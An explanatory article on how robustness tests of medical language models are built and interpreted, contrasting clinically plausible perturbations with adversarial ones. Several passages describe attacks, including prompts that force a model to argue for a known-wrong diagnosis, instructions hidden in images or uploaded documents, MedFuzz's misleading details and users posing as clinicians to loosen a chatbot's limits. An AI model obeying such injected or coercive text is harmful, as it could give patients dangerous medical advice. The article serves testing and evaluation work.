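# Clinical Plausibility as a Standard for Robustness Tests of Medical Language Models

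## What robustness tests of medical language models measure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many medical questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that over 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, and cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 15.6% used it for clinical queries. A nurse may paste in half a note, a patient may forget which tablets she takes, and someone else may type hastily on a phone. A model that does well on clean, complete questions may do worse on these. A robustness test checks for this by deliberately changing the prompt (the text sent to the model) and recording whether the answer gets worse. Such a change is usually called a perturbation.

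Testers can change a prompt in ways that no patient or clinician would. Clinical plausibility is the degree to which a prompt's content and form could arise in ordinary clinical communication, documentation or patient use. It matters because readers tend to treat published failure rates as forecasts of what will happen in a clinic, though many are not.

### One case from start to finish

In an invented example, the baseline prompt is a vignette, a short written patient case used as a test item. A 61-year-old woman has had pressure in her chest for 40 minutes. It began at rest, and she is sweating. She takes 50 mg of metoprolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, twice a day. The model must decide how soon she needs care, choosing between an ambulance now, an appointment today, an appointment this week and care at home. It picks the ambulance, which physicians agreed beforehand is the right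 answer.

The tester then sends the same facts as the woman might type them herself, in lower case, with the drug's name misspelt and the sweating mentioned last. The model now chooses a same-day appointment. This is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the reference standard requires. The tester records a flip because the answer has changed from right to wrong.

Over 200 such cases, the model might give 160 correct answers at baseline. After the rewording, 24 of those become incorrect, while 8 of the 40 initially incorrect answers become correct. The flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect, is 24/160, or 15%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The flip rate looks worse than this 8-point drop mainly because it ignores the 8 answers that became correct.

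Any such count needs two checks. The first is perturbation validity, which means the answer key is still right after the change. If the rewording had dropped the sweating and the onset at rest, physicians might no longer insist on an ambulance, and an answer counted as a failure could reflect the tester's mistake instead of the model's. Validity is separate from plausibility, because whether the key still holds doesn't depend on how realistic the message is. The second check is to send the baseline several times as well, because models usually generate text with some randomness and an answer can change between runs even when the prompt hasn't.

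Many testers try several perturbations on each case and report the worst-case error rate, which is the share of cases in which at least one perturbation makes the model fail. This rate rises with the number of perturbations tried. If each of five rewordings had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, about 23% of cases would count as failures (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Robustness, reliability and accuracy

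The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability and robustness from international standards. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". For a medical language model, this means maintaining performance when inputs, context or data change.

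Robustness is different from accuracy and from reliability. A model that told every patient to call an ambulance would have a flip rate of zero however the messages were reworded, but its advice would be wrong for patients with a sore throat. A model that scored 95% on tidy vignettes and 70% on the same cases in patients' own words would be accurate under one condition but not robust. A model that gave the right advice on nine out of ten runs of an identical prompt would have a reliability problem unrelated to any perturbation.

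Some tests measure only whether the output changes. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, gave six synthetic acute-care cases, each with three timepoints, to three models small enough to run on a workstation. Harada wrote a neutral baseline prompt and 20 light variations on it, which differed in features such as politeness, punctuation, urgency and intended audience. The models returned probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, and Harada measured how far each variation shifted these from the baseline using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Average distances ranged from 0.126 to 0.306, and the actions shifted more than the diagnoses throughout. At the last timepoint, the top-ranked action differed from the baseline's in 25% to 58% of comparisons,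 depending on the model and its general instructions.

That is a lot of switching for changes of tone. But the measure counts a switch from a wrong action to a right one the same as the reverse, and Harada expressly declines to interpret the results as clinical error. Frontier models of unknown size may not behave like these three.

 Harada's three have between 12 and 21 billion parameters, and much larger commercial models could prove steadier, or unsteady in other ways.

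In healthcare, "robustness" also covers more than changes in wording. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identified eight concepts of robustness in 274 studies, including robustness to missing data, mislabelled training examples and the move to a new hospital. It separates input perturbations, which are mostly unintentional, from adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the input to change the prediction. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a test set in 15 languages, defines robustness through naturally occurring variation but classes misspelt medical terms and confusing abbreviations as "adversarial noise", so it is safer to check a test's prompts than to rely on its label.

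### Exam questions, graded conversations and LLM judges

Testers rarely write all their cases from scratch. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a widely used source of vignettes assembled from real and mock medical board exams. The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. The best system tested in the paper got 36.7% of these right, but that score no longer reflects current systems.

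MedQA makes flips easy to count because each answer is a letter that can be checked against a key, but its questions are not very realistic. One sample question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination and gives his temperature, blood pressure, pulse, urinalysis, microscopy and negative urine culture, followed by four possible causes. Few people write to a chatbot like that, so the baseline differs from ordinary use even before the tester changes the wording.

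HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has no answer options. The model writes the next reply in a health conversation, and a grader checks that reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Zheng and colleagues describe the conversations as largely model-generated, not transcripts of patients, so an open format does not by itself make a test realistic.

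*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not contain, and the grader marks it as met or not met. A conversation's score is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average over conversations. Suppose the rubric for the woman with chest pressure gives 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 5 for telling her not to drive, and −8 for suggesting an antacid first. A reply that meets only the first and third criteria scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. A perturbation can therefore lower a model's score without turning a right answer into a wrong one.

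Physicians cannot regrade thousands of replies for every model and every perturbation, so a language model, called an LLM judge, grades them instead. Researchers compare the judge's verdicts with physicians' using macro F1, which averages the F1 score (a balance of missed and false verdicts) for "met" and for "not met", with 1 as perfect agreement. By this measure, a good judge is roughly as trustworthy as a second physician. HealthBench's judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, originally scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 on a new sample of 3,000 graded responses. The physicians themselves disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different judge scored 0.698, while physicians scored against one another reached 0.672. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) instead found higher agreement among physicians, at 0.728 compared with 0.667 to 0.674 for judges, but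 on a small subset of 52 cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of physician disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Many plausible perturbations remove context or make the phrasing ambiguous, so more realistic tests may well get noisier grades.

### Where the methods came from

The main techniques began outside medicine. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trace adversarial examples back at least to spam, whose senders altered spellings to get past filters. The modern work started with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made an image classifier fail by searching for a hardly perceptible change that maximised the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014),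 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", a description that excludes accidental changes such as unintended blur in a photograph.

Text posed a new difficulty, because changing one word can change the right answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this by adding a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph and leaving the rest unchanged. They required that a human would still judge the answer correct (in effect, perturbation validity) and that the changed item stay close to the original, but not that the paragraph be one anybody would write. The average F1 score across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

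Jia and Liang also tested people on the altered items. Their main method uses the most damaging of up to five versions of each item, and on that measure human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5. With a single random distractor, human scores fell only to 89.2. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to count when only the worst of several answers is scored.

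Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, has military origins. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it from a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which used it on classified computer systems in the 1980s. The term broadened with generative AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that it increasingly means provoking a model into any undesired or incorrect response, whether or not the response involves a security breach.

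Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found little agreement on what red-teaming includes or what counts as success. In some of the exercises they reviewed, testers short of time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. This is a sensible way to collect failures, but it gives no useful estimate of how common they are.

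Finlayson and colleagues brought adversarial examples into medicine by attacking classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They had a real adversary in mind, someone who stands to gain money if an algorithm confirms the wrong diagnosis. *MedFuzz* (2024) applied the idea to language models, using exam vignettes. In one vignette, about a 59-year-old woman with aches all over, the attack added African descent and a family history of sickle cell disease to pull the model towards a wrong answer about her hip. Real patients have such histories, but the test is adversarial because the attack selected the detail for its power to mislead.

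### Two changes to one chest-pain prompt

In one changed prompt, the woman with chest pressure writes that she takes 25 mg of metoprolol twice a day, misremembering her prescription for 50 mg. Her message is a misleading prompt, which is one that contains confusing, incomplete or false information for any reason. The correct answer stays the same, because her symptoms call for an ambulance at either dose. If the model now suggests a same-day appointment instead, a hospital has learned that an honest mistake its patients could make can change the model's advice. The hospital can act on this, for instance by taking doses from the pharmacy record and running the test again.

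In another changed prompt, the tester leaves the facts alone but states that the correct answer is an appointment this week, which the tester knows is false, and tells the model to explain why. This is an adversarial prompt, designed to exploit a weakness of the model rather than to get clinical help. If the model complies and argues fluently for waiting, the spreadsheet shows the same change of answer as before. But the hospital has learned that an instruction can override the medical facts, which matters if outsiders can get text into the prompt, for example through an uploaded document. It is debatable whether the reply is even a mistake, because the old answer key no longer fits the new task. A lecturer preparing a class on missed heart attacks might want exactly that text.

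Published studies contain both sorts of test. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that only a third of the tests it reviewed were clinically plausible.

A hospital mostly wants to know a model's routine error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong or unsafe in ordinary use. This rate depends on the mix of prompts the model receives. If p is the share of each kind of prompt and e is the model's error rate on that kind, the routine error rate is p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ and so on. A robustness test estimates e for the kind of prompt the tester has built, but it does not estimate p. To use invented numbers, if one message in ten misstates a dose and the misstatement turns 4% of those answers from right to wrong, that adds 4 errors per 1,000 messages. The order to defend a wrong answer might cause an error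 80% of the time but add almost no errors overall, because hardly any patient sends one. Testing with such an order is a stress test, a test under deliberately hard conditions, which shows that failures exist but not how often they occur in use.

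## Stating the claim and finding out how real prompts vary

The better test depends on what the tester wants to claim. Either the misremembered dose or the order to defend a wrong answer can show that the model can be made to fail. To say how often the model fails in a clinic, the tester needs prompts from that clinic. To say that a wrong dose causes worse advice, the tester has to show that the dose, and nothing else, changed the answer. These claims are easy to confuse because the results all look like percentages.

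### What each claim needs

One example is enough to show that a model can be made to fail, provided the answer key is right and the failure recurs when the tester sends the prompt again. It doesn't matter how the tester found the prompt, or whether anyone would ever write it. It is much harder to show that the model can't be made to fail. If 100 prompts of some kind produce no failures, the failure rate on that kind could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and the tester has learned nothing about other kinds.

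To claim that the model fails in a given share of routine prompts, researchers need a random sample of the prompts people actually send and a grader with a known error rate. The sample also has to be large, since estimating a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 prompts.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) came closer to this than most. For the study, 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared everything they had ever asked ChatGPT, including 15,555 conversations about health. An LLM judge scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

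These prompts are clearly plausible, but the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes errors in routine use today. The participants were paid crowdworkers, and their conversations go back to December 2022, so the data mix old models with new ones. Long conversations also have more chances to be flagged than short ones, because each conversation is judged by its worst reply. One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, but a single reader who already knew the rating may have been inclined to agree with it.

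The rate also depended on the information the judge had. For 5,657 conversations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had health details from the user's earlier chats, and giving these to the judge raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, fasting advice that is fine for most adults may be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A published failure rate therefore needs to be reported with the user group, the dates, the model version, the grader and the information the grader had.

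To show that a particular change causes different advice, a tester needs pairs of prompts that differ only in that change. The rewording in the first chest-pain example wouldn't do, because it changed the capitals, the spelling of the drug and where the sweating was mentioned. To test the spelling, the tester would change only the spelling and send both versions many times. If the model chose the ambulance in 19 of 20 runs with the drug spelt correctly and in 11 of 20 with it misspelt, the misspelling probably matters in this case. As a control, the tester could misspell an unimportant word instead, which would show whether the drug's name matters or whether any typo has the same effect.

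Each case serves as its own baseline in this kind of comparison, so the tester doesn't need a random sample of real prompts. The tester does need many cases to generalise, and the comparison doesn't measure how often patients misspell the names of their drugs.

### Writing the specification first

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose that testers begin by writing down what the model has to withstand. They reviewed over 50 biomedical foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and found no robustness assessment at all for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, which they found for 33.3% of the models. They consider this evidence weak because nobody generally knows how the datasets are related. Only 9.8% of the models had been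 tested on data from an external site.

Their robustness specification lists the priorities for one task, which are the situations that the developers expect in use and want the model to handle. Each priority includes a way the input can degrade and a measure of performance that should hold up when it does.

Xian and colleagues contrast this with the threat-based tests common in machine learning, which allow any change within a fixed distance of the original. For text, this is usually edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other. Edit distance is convenient for proving guarantees but a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "50 mg" to "500 mg" takes one edit and multiplies the dose by ten, while changing "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" takes many edits and keeps the same meaning. Some changes,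 such as an ordinary typo, would qualify under both approaches.

Xian and colleagues sketch a specification for a patient-facing chatbot that helps people choose over-the-counter medicines. It covers conversations of up to 12 turns, incomplete patient information, dose limits, drug interactions, typos, paraphrases, requests for prescription drugs and questions about drugs that don't exist. They also sketch one for a clinician-facing tool that drafts reports on MRI scans, and much of it concerns scanners and image quality.

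A tool that searches patients' records is a better example of a language model that clinicians use. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which Duke University Health System built to answer clinicians' questions about a single patient's chart. In April 2026, clinicians checking its discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke's team instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. Anyone writing a specification for a similar tool would want to give doses written in prose high priority.

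The table gives example entries for both uses. In the pharmacy case, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks for ibuprofen for a sore knee. The right answer is to advise against it, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The entries for the chart tool are invented, except for the doses written in prose.

| Tool | Expected situation | Change to the test case | What a correct answer must do |
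|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chatbot | Typos | "Ibuprofen" becomes "ibuprofin" | Advise against it |
| Pharmacy chatbot | Missing information | The patient leaves out the warfarin | Ask what else she takes |
| Pharmacy chatbot | History that arrives late | She mentions warfarin only in her fifth message | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Pharmacy chatbot | Request outside the tool's remit | She asks for a prescription painkiller instead | Decline and refer her |
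| Chart tool | Doses in prose | "50 mg twice a day" becomes "one 50 mg tablet with breakfast and another with dinner" | Copy the wording without calculating |
| Chart tool | Conflicting records | One note gives 25 mg and another 50 mg | Report both, with their sources |
| Chart tool | Shorthand | "Shortness of breath" becomes "SOB" | Find the same notes |

Leaving out the warfarin changes the right answer. A tester who fills in the last column before running the test has to notice this, and will find it harder to redefine failure after seeing the results.

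The proposal's weak point is the source of its priorities. Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse specifications, but their two examples include no pass marks or data on how often each situation arises.

Duke's rules for sharing saved prompts require a team to evaluate at least 30 runs before a prompt spreads to roughly 6 to 20 users. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Even 30 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

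### Errors, misuse and attacks in law

The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes mistakes from attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. A separate paragraph requires the systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their behaviour. The first rule covers a patient who misremembers her dose, and the second covers someone who hides an instruction in an uploaded document.

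The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the system's intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. An example is asking the over-the-counter chatbot about a prescription heart drug. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a very similar definition. That definition covers lay and professional users and includes deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

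So a prompt can still fall within a manufacturer's responsibility when the user was trying to get round the rules. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) notes, for example, that people sometimes pose as clinicians so that a chatbot will be more open with health advice. But neither the Act nor the standard specifies how common a behaviour must be to count as foreseeable. Foreseeability is a good reason to include a situation in the specification, but it doesn't help estimate how often that situation occurs.

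The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* places medical devices in the later group. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, found that the amendments as first proposed changed the timing of Articles 9 to 15 but not their content. That content is general, and Xian and colleagues complain that the Act recognises natural and adversarial robustness without enough detail to guide a test in any particular field. They propose specifications to supply that detail.

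### What people ask for

Usage logs are the best evidence of what people want from a model. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest set on health, over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. About 40% were requests for general information, and nearly one in five were about the symptoms or conditions of the user or someone else. One in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned another person, such as a child or a parent. Changing "I have chest pressure" to "my mother has chest pressure" is therefore a plausible perturbation, and a daughter may well not know the dose of her mother's tablets.

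These logs can't show how people phrase things. To protect privacy, Microsoft had a language model replace each conversation with a short English summary, which removed every typo and half-finished sentence. The researchers worked from these summaries. About 55% of the conversations weren't originally in English.

For clinicians, Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 Scout tasks from 2,635 users. The most common request, at 40.4%, was for a summary or synthesis of the record. Attending physicians asked for this in about half of their tasks, while registered nurses more often wanted something evaluated or worked out, such as whether a patient met certain criteria.

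Clinicians also reused many prompts. Saved prompts accounted for 19.0% of tasks, and unsaved prompts that had appeared on more than one patient's record accounted for another 26.5%. The wording of these prompts stays the same from patient to patient while the record changes, so tests should vary the record instead of introducing new typos on every run. Saved prompts were also more elaborate, with multi-part instructions in 93.2% of cases, compared with 31.7% for one-off prompts.

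The Duke logs are limited to a single health system, and because Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, they contain little evidence of how clinicians ask for a second opinion. The most active fifth of users also produced 59.0% of the tasks, so a random sample of tasks would mostly show how heavy users write.

Testers without access to logs can use published collections, but the mix of questions varies widely between them. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies 12.0% of the questions in HealthSearchQA, a set of web searches, as symptom checks, compared with 37.5% for HealthBench and 52.3% for the test portion of MedRedQA, which comes from Reddit. For clinicians' prompts, testers can use HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases according to *InclusionMed* (2026). That is enough to compare models but not to measure rare habits, since a habit found in 1% of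 clinicians' prompts would appear about five times.

### How people write

Real messages are short. Paruchuri and colleagues collected 11,000 English health conversations from two public sets of chatbot logs and found that user messages averaged 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the depression conversations studied in *PSI-Bench* (2026), real patients averaged 18 words per message, while simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319.

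Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, which compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations, some about health, with simulated versions of the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words over about seven turns. Language models told to act as users wrote 309 to 2,102 words and volunteered more about themselves. A grammar checker gave the real users an error rate of 9.17, compared with 2 to 3 for four of the seven simulators. One simulator trained on real chat logs scored 10.77, so the problem isn't inevitable. Still, a tester who asks a language model for "realistic patient messages" should expect prompts that are too long, too grammatical and too informative.

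The conversations in that comparison all had at least four user turns, which is unusual. In Paruchuri and colleagues' collection, 55% of conversations had only one user turn. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examined 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot around the time of 956 clinic visits, and the share there was 81.5%. So a model that asks a good follow-up question often won't get a reply.

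In a realistic test, which words are misspelled matters as much as how many. *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Consumer-Generated Content on Health Care* (2015) classified 271 misspellings from health posts by the public and found that 55.7% were in everyday words, not medical ones. It reports an abbreviation ratio of 0.98% in such posts and 33.6% in medical records. A test that misspells only drug names is therefore harsher than one that reflects ordinary typing, and a test that writes patients' messages in a doctor's shorthand is implausible.

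Testers can count misspellings in their own logs by looking up each word in a dictionary, as *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries Originating From Personal Computers and Smart Devices* (2014) did with a list of 275,270 words. This method misses wrong words that are spelt correctly, such as "loose" for "lose", and flags the name of any drug newer than the dictionary.

Missing facts are the hardest thing to measure, because the log doesn't contain them. Paruchuri and colleagues found people who asked for a treatment and only later disclosed something that ruled it out. One wanted to lower a laboratory value, then added that a clinician had called it genetic. The messages patients send their own doctors through patient portals offer an indirect measure. *Using large language model to guide patients to create efficient and comprehensive* cites a review of 5 million portal messages in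 which about 30% of threads ran to three or more messages, and attributes part of this to incomplete first messages. For example, a patient asking for a COVID-19 antiviral may not say when the symptoms began. But threads also grow long for other reasons, and some missing facts go unnoticed.

Doctors interviewed for *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* said that many patients don't know what information a physician needs to make a decision. Patients may also leave out facts deliberately. In a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who use chatbots for health were split on whether they felt comfortable sharing personal health information with them. So leaving out a fact is clearly a plausible perturbation, but this evidence doesn't show how often patients do it.

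The data are better for leading questions, which suggest their own answer, as in "Will this drug work for my condition?" Paruchuri and colleagues found them in about 23% of messages that asked about treatment. Most were harmless, but when two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18. Multiplying the two rates suggests that around 5% of messages about treatment suggest an inappropriate treatment, though the sample is small and anything from 3% to 8% is plausible.

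The messages in the collection are probably tidier than what people usually write. Its compilers removed toxic conversations, and their filtering instructions allowed them to drop messages too garbled to classify. Users may also have been more guarded than usual if they knew their chats could become public.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects questions with false assumptions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to the public. In one example, a person who has found a small bump under an armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. The researchers used a language model to select cases where the clinician corrected a premise instead of answering the question as asked, and kept 1,103 of 33,090.

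That is 3.3%, but it shouldn't be used as the frequency of false assumptions. It counts only those that a clinician chose to correct, and the researchers discarded cases that depended on information outside the post. The model also missed some. A physician checked 60 unflagged cases and found one that the model should have flagged. At that rate, it would have missed about 530 among the roughly 32,000 unflagged cases, or a third of all the cases it should have flagged. One case is very weak evidence for this estimate, but the true share could easily be 5% or more. These people were also writing to human doctors, mostly before chatbots were common.

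Emotional language seems fairly common in portal messages. Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, coded 1,100 messages to primary care doctors at a Pennsylvania health system. Patients stated an emotion in 100 of them, and in 86 of those the emotion was negative, most often fear or worry. The researchers counted sentences in capitals, exclamation marks and the word "ugh" as anger or frustration. Nearly half of the 1,100 messages described some difficulty without necessarily naming a feeling. The researchers deliberately oversampled non-White patients, so these shares aren't exact for the whole health system.

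Paruchuri and colleagues found negative interactions in only 1.99% of chatbot conversations, but they counted disagreement with the chatbot as well as distress, so the two figures aren't comparable. The portal messages do show that the features occur together. In one message, which spelled "didnt" without an apostrophe, a patient had skipped a blood thinner for two days, then "got scared and started taking it again". A tester who adds only fear, or only a typo, can isolate a cause but will produce a message simpler than many real ones.

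Clinicians' notes contain other kinds of errors, which vary with the stage at which the model reads them. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) counted 3,892 errors in 75 discharge summaries straight after speech recognition, or about 52 each. By the time doctors had signed them, 163 remained, or about two each. The remaining errors were more often serious, with 30% involving clinical information, such as a diagnosis or a medication, compared with 15% in the raw dictation. Deletions were the most common type at both stages. A realistic test for a model that reads signed notes would therefore drop one or two words from each note rather than introduce fifty errors. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2018, so a hospital should check its own notes before using these rates.

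The same goes for patients' messages, and a modest sample is enough to start with. If 5% of a random sample of 400 prompts contain a false assumption, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%. Most of the work is agreeing on what to count. Shetty and colleagues went through 500 messages in batches of 50 and revised their definitions after each batch. Two coders then reached good agreement on 100 new messages (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

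## Telling a realistic perturbation from an adversarial one

Counts of typos, missing facts and leading questions show what real prompts contain, but not whether a particular test prompt is realistic. Most test prompts have never appeared word for word in anyone's logs, so someone has to judge them. Chang and colleagues included rules for doing this in their May 2026 review of robustness tests. The rules sort many prompts sensibly, but they don't fully cover some common kinds of test.

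### The decision rules

Two physicians read the studies for the review and decided whether each test mimicked a real clinical situation. They answered yes if a practising clinician "could plausibly pose" the question or task in routine communication or documentation to help make a decision. The reason for asking and the form in which the information appears have to be realistic, but the information itself can be wrong. A nurse who miscopies a dose from an old letter, for example, is still asking a real question.

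Allowing false information in plausible prompts is sensible. *MTDiag* (2026), which introduces a dataset of diagnostic conversations, notes that patients routinely make errors of comprehension, recall and expression when they give their history. Clinicians will repeat some of these errors when they pass on what patients tell them. If only accurate prompts counted as plausible, no realistic test could show how a model handles these errors.

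The physicians judged a test implausible when it relied mainly on adversarial intent, input that doesn't look clinical, or a kind of exchange that is unlikely in routine work. They then discussed what was wrong with each implausible test and settled on three types of violation.

Intentional misrepresentation means adversarial or deceptive intent that wouldn't arise in real clinical interactions. The main sign is that a prompt is written to mislead the model, whereas a real user would want to clear something up or reach a decision. Examples include asking the model to explain why an incorrect answer choice is correct and hiding instructions in an image. The borderline cases involve false information. Chang and colleagues don't count it as a violation if the error could plausibly come from a patient's memory, a mistake at handover or incomplete notes, and the prompt presents it as something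 to clarify. They do count it if the prompt is meant to deceive the model or force it to accept a false premise.

In an attribute mutation, the tester changes a fundamental fact about the patient, such as their sex. The rule applies when a study uses an explicit instruction to swap, such as "Please swap the gender in the following text." Chang and colleagues exempt changes that the prompt presents as a correction or as a later update in a coherent timeline.

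A workflow violation is input that doesn't fit any real clinical process. Missing information is acceptable if the prompt describes it as a clinician would, with words such as "unknown", "not available" or "not documented", but mechanically chopped-up prompts and artificial placeholders are violations. One test, for example, replaces important medical terms with "[MASK]", a marker that some older language models learned to fill in during training.

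Chang and colleagues call their classification preliminary and suggest that later researchers rate several aspects of realism separately. They designed it to sort whole studies, so applying it to single prompts goes slightly beyond its intended use.

### The rules applied to one patient

In the table, a doctor asks a model about the woman with chest pressure, whose correct metoprolol dose is 50 mg twice a day. All the prompts are invented. Troponin is a blood test for damage to the heart muscle.

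| What the prompt contains | Verdict under the rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She thinks she takes 25 mg of metoprolol twice a day" | Plausible | The error comes from the patient's memory |
| "Troponin not available" | Plausible | Clinicians describe missing results like this |
| "Troponin", then the word MASK in square brackets | Workflow violation | Clinicians don't use this placeholder |
| "My senior colleague thinks this is reflux. Do you agree?" | Plausible | The opinion is wrong, but the doctor wants to check it |
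| "Explain why reflux is the correct diagnosis", from a tester who knows it isn't | Intentional misrepresentation | The prompt forces a false premise on the model |
| "She enjoyed her grandson's birthday party on Sunday" | Plausible | Patients say such things, and some end up in the notes |
| The original message with "man" in place of "woman" | Attribute mutation | The tester swapped the patient's sex for no clinical reason |
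| "Correction: the patient is a man. Reception entered the wrong sex" | Plausible | The message explains the change |

"Troponin not available" and the bracketed placeholder carry the same information. If the model makes more errors with the placeholder, that result is of little use to a hospital whose staff never type one. The tester can fix this test by changing the wording. The instruction to defend a reflux diagnosis is harder to fix, because having the doctor ask for an opinion instead makes it a different test.

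Whether small talk is a realistic or an adversarial perturbation depends on how much is added and where. For *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?* (2024), Safrai, Azaria and colleagues asked 35 online workers for sentences they might say to a friend, such as one about biking to the park and watching the birds for an hour. The researchers put these sentences into the third person and inserted one after every sentence of a medical licensing question.

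They had in mind software that writes up recorded visits, where people do make small talk. But no visit alternates so regularly between symptoms and news of the patient's week. Chang and colleagues coded this test as intentional misrepresentation, but workflow violation seems a better fit because nothing in the test is meant to deceive the model about the patient.

Safrai and colleagues asked for small talk between friends because they wanted the correct answers to stay the same. Small talk with a doctor is more likely to change them. If a woman with chest pressure mentions that she cycled for an hour yesterday without trouble, her doctor learns something about her heart. So the more naturally a tester works irrelevant remarks into a case, the more carefully a physician has to check that they are irrelevant.

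### Intent often isn't visible in the text

Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.1 mmol/L, which is normal, but the prompt gives it as 7.1, which is high enough to stop the heart. A nurse may have mistyped the value, or a tester may have chosen it to make the model recommend emergency treatment the patient doesn't need. The model receives the same text either way, so its answers will differ only by chance, and the prompt is equally plausible whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

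The rule on intentional misrepresentation works well when the purpose is clear from the prompt's wording, as in an order to defend a wrong answer. When the prompt only states a false fact, a reviewer has to rely on how the researchers describe their purpose. Two teams could then send identical prompts and get opposite verdicts because one described them as attacks and the other as documentation errors.

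Researchers don't use these labels consistently, as Ghosh and colleagues' use of "adversarial noise" showed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) separates adversarial vulnerability from natural robustness, which it defines as stability under "benign input variations". The distinction is useful for typos and paraphrases, but not for the potassium result. Whether that error is benign depends on who made it and why, and the model has no information about either.

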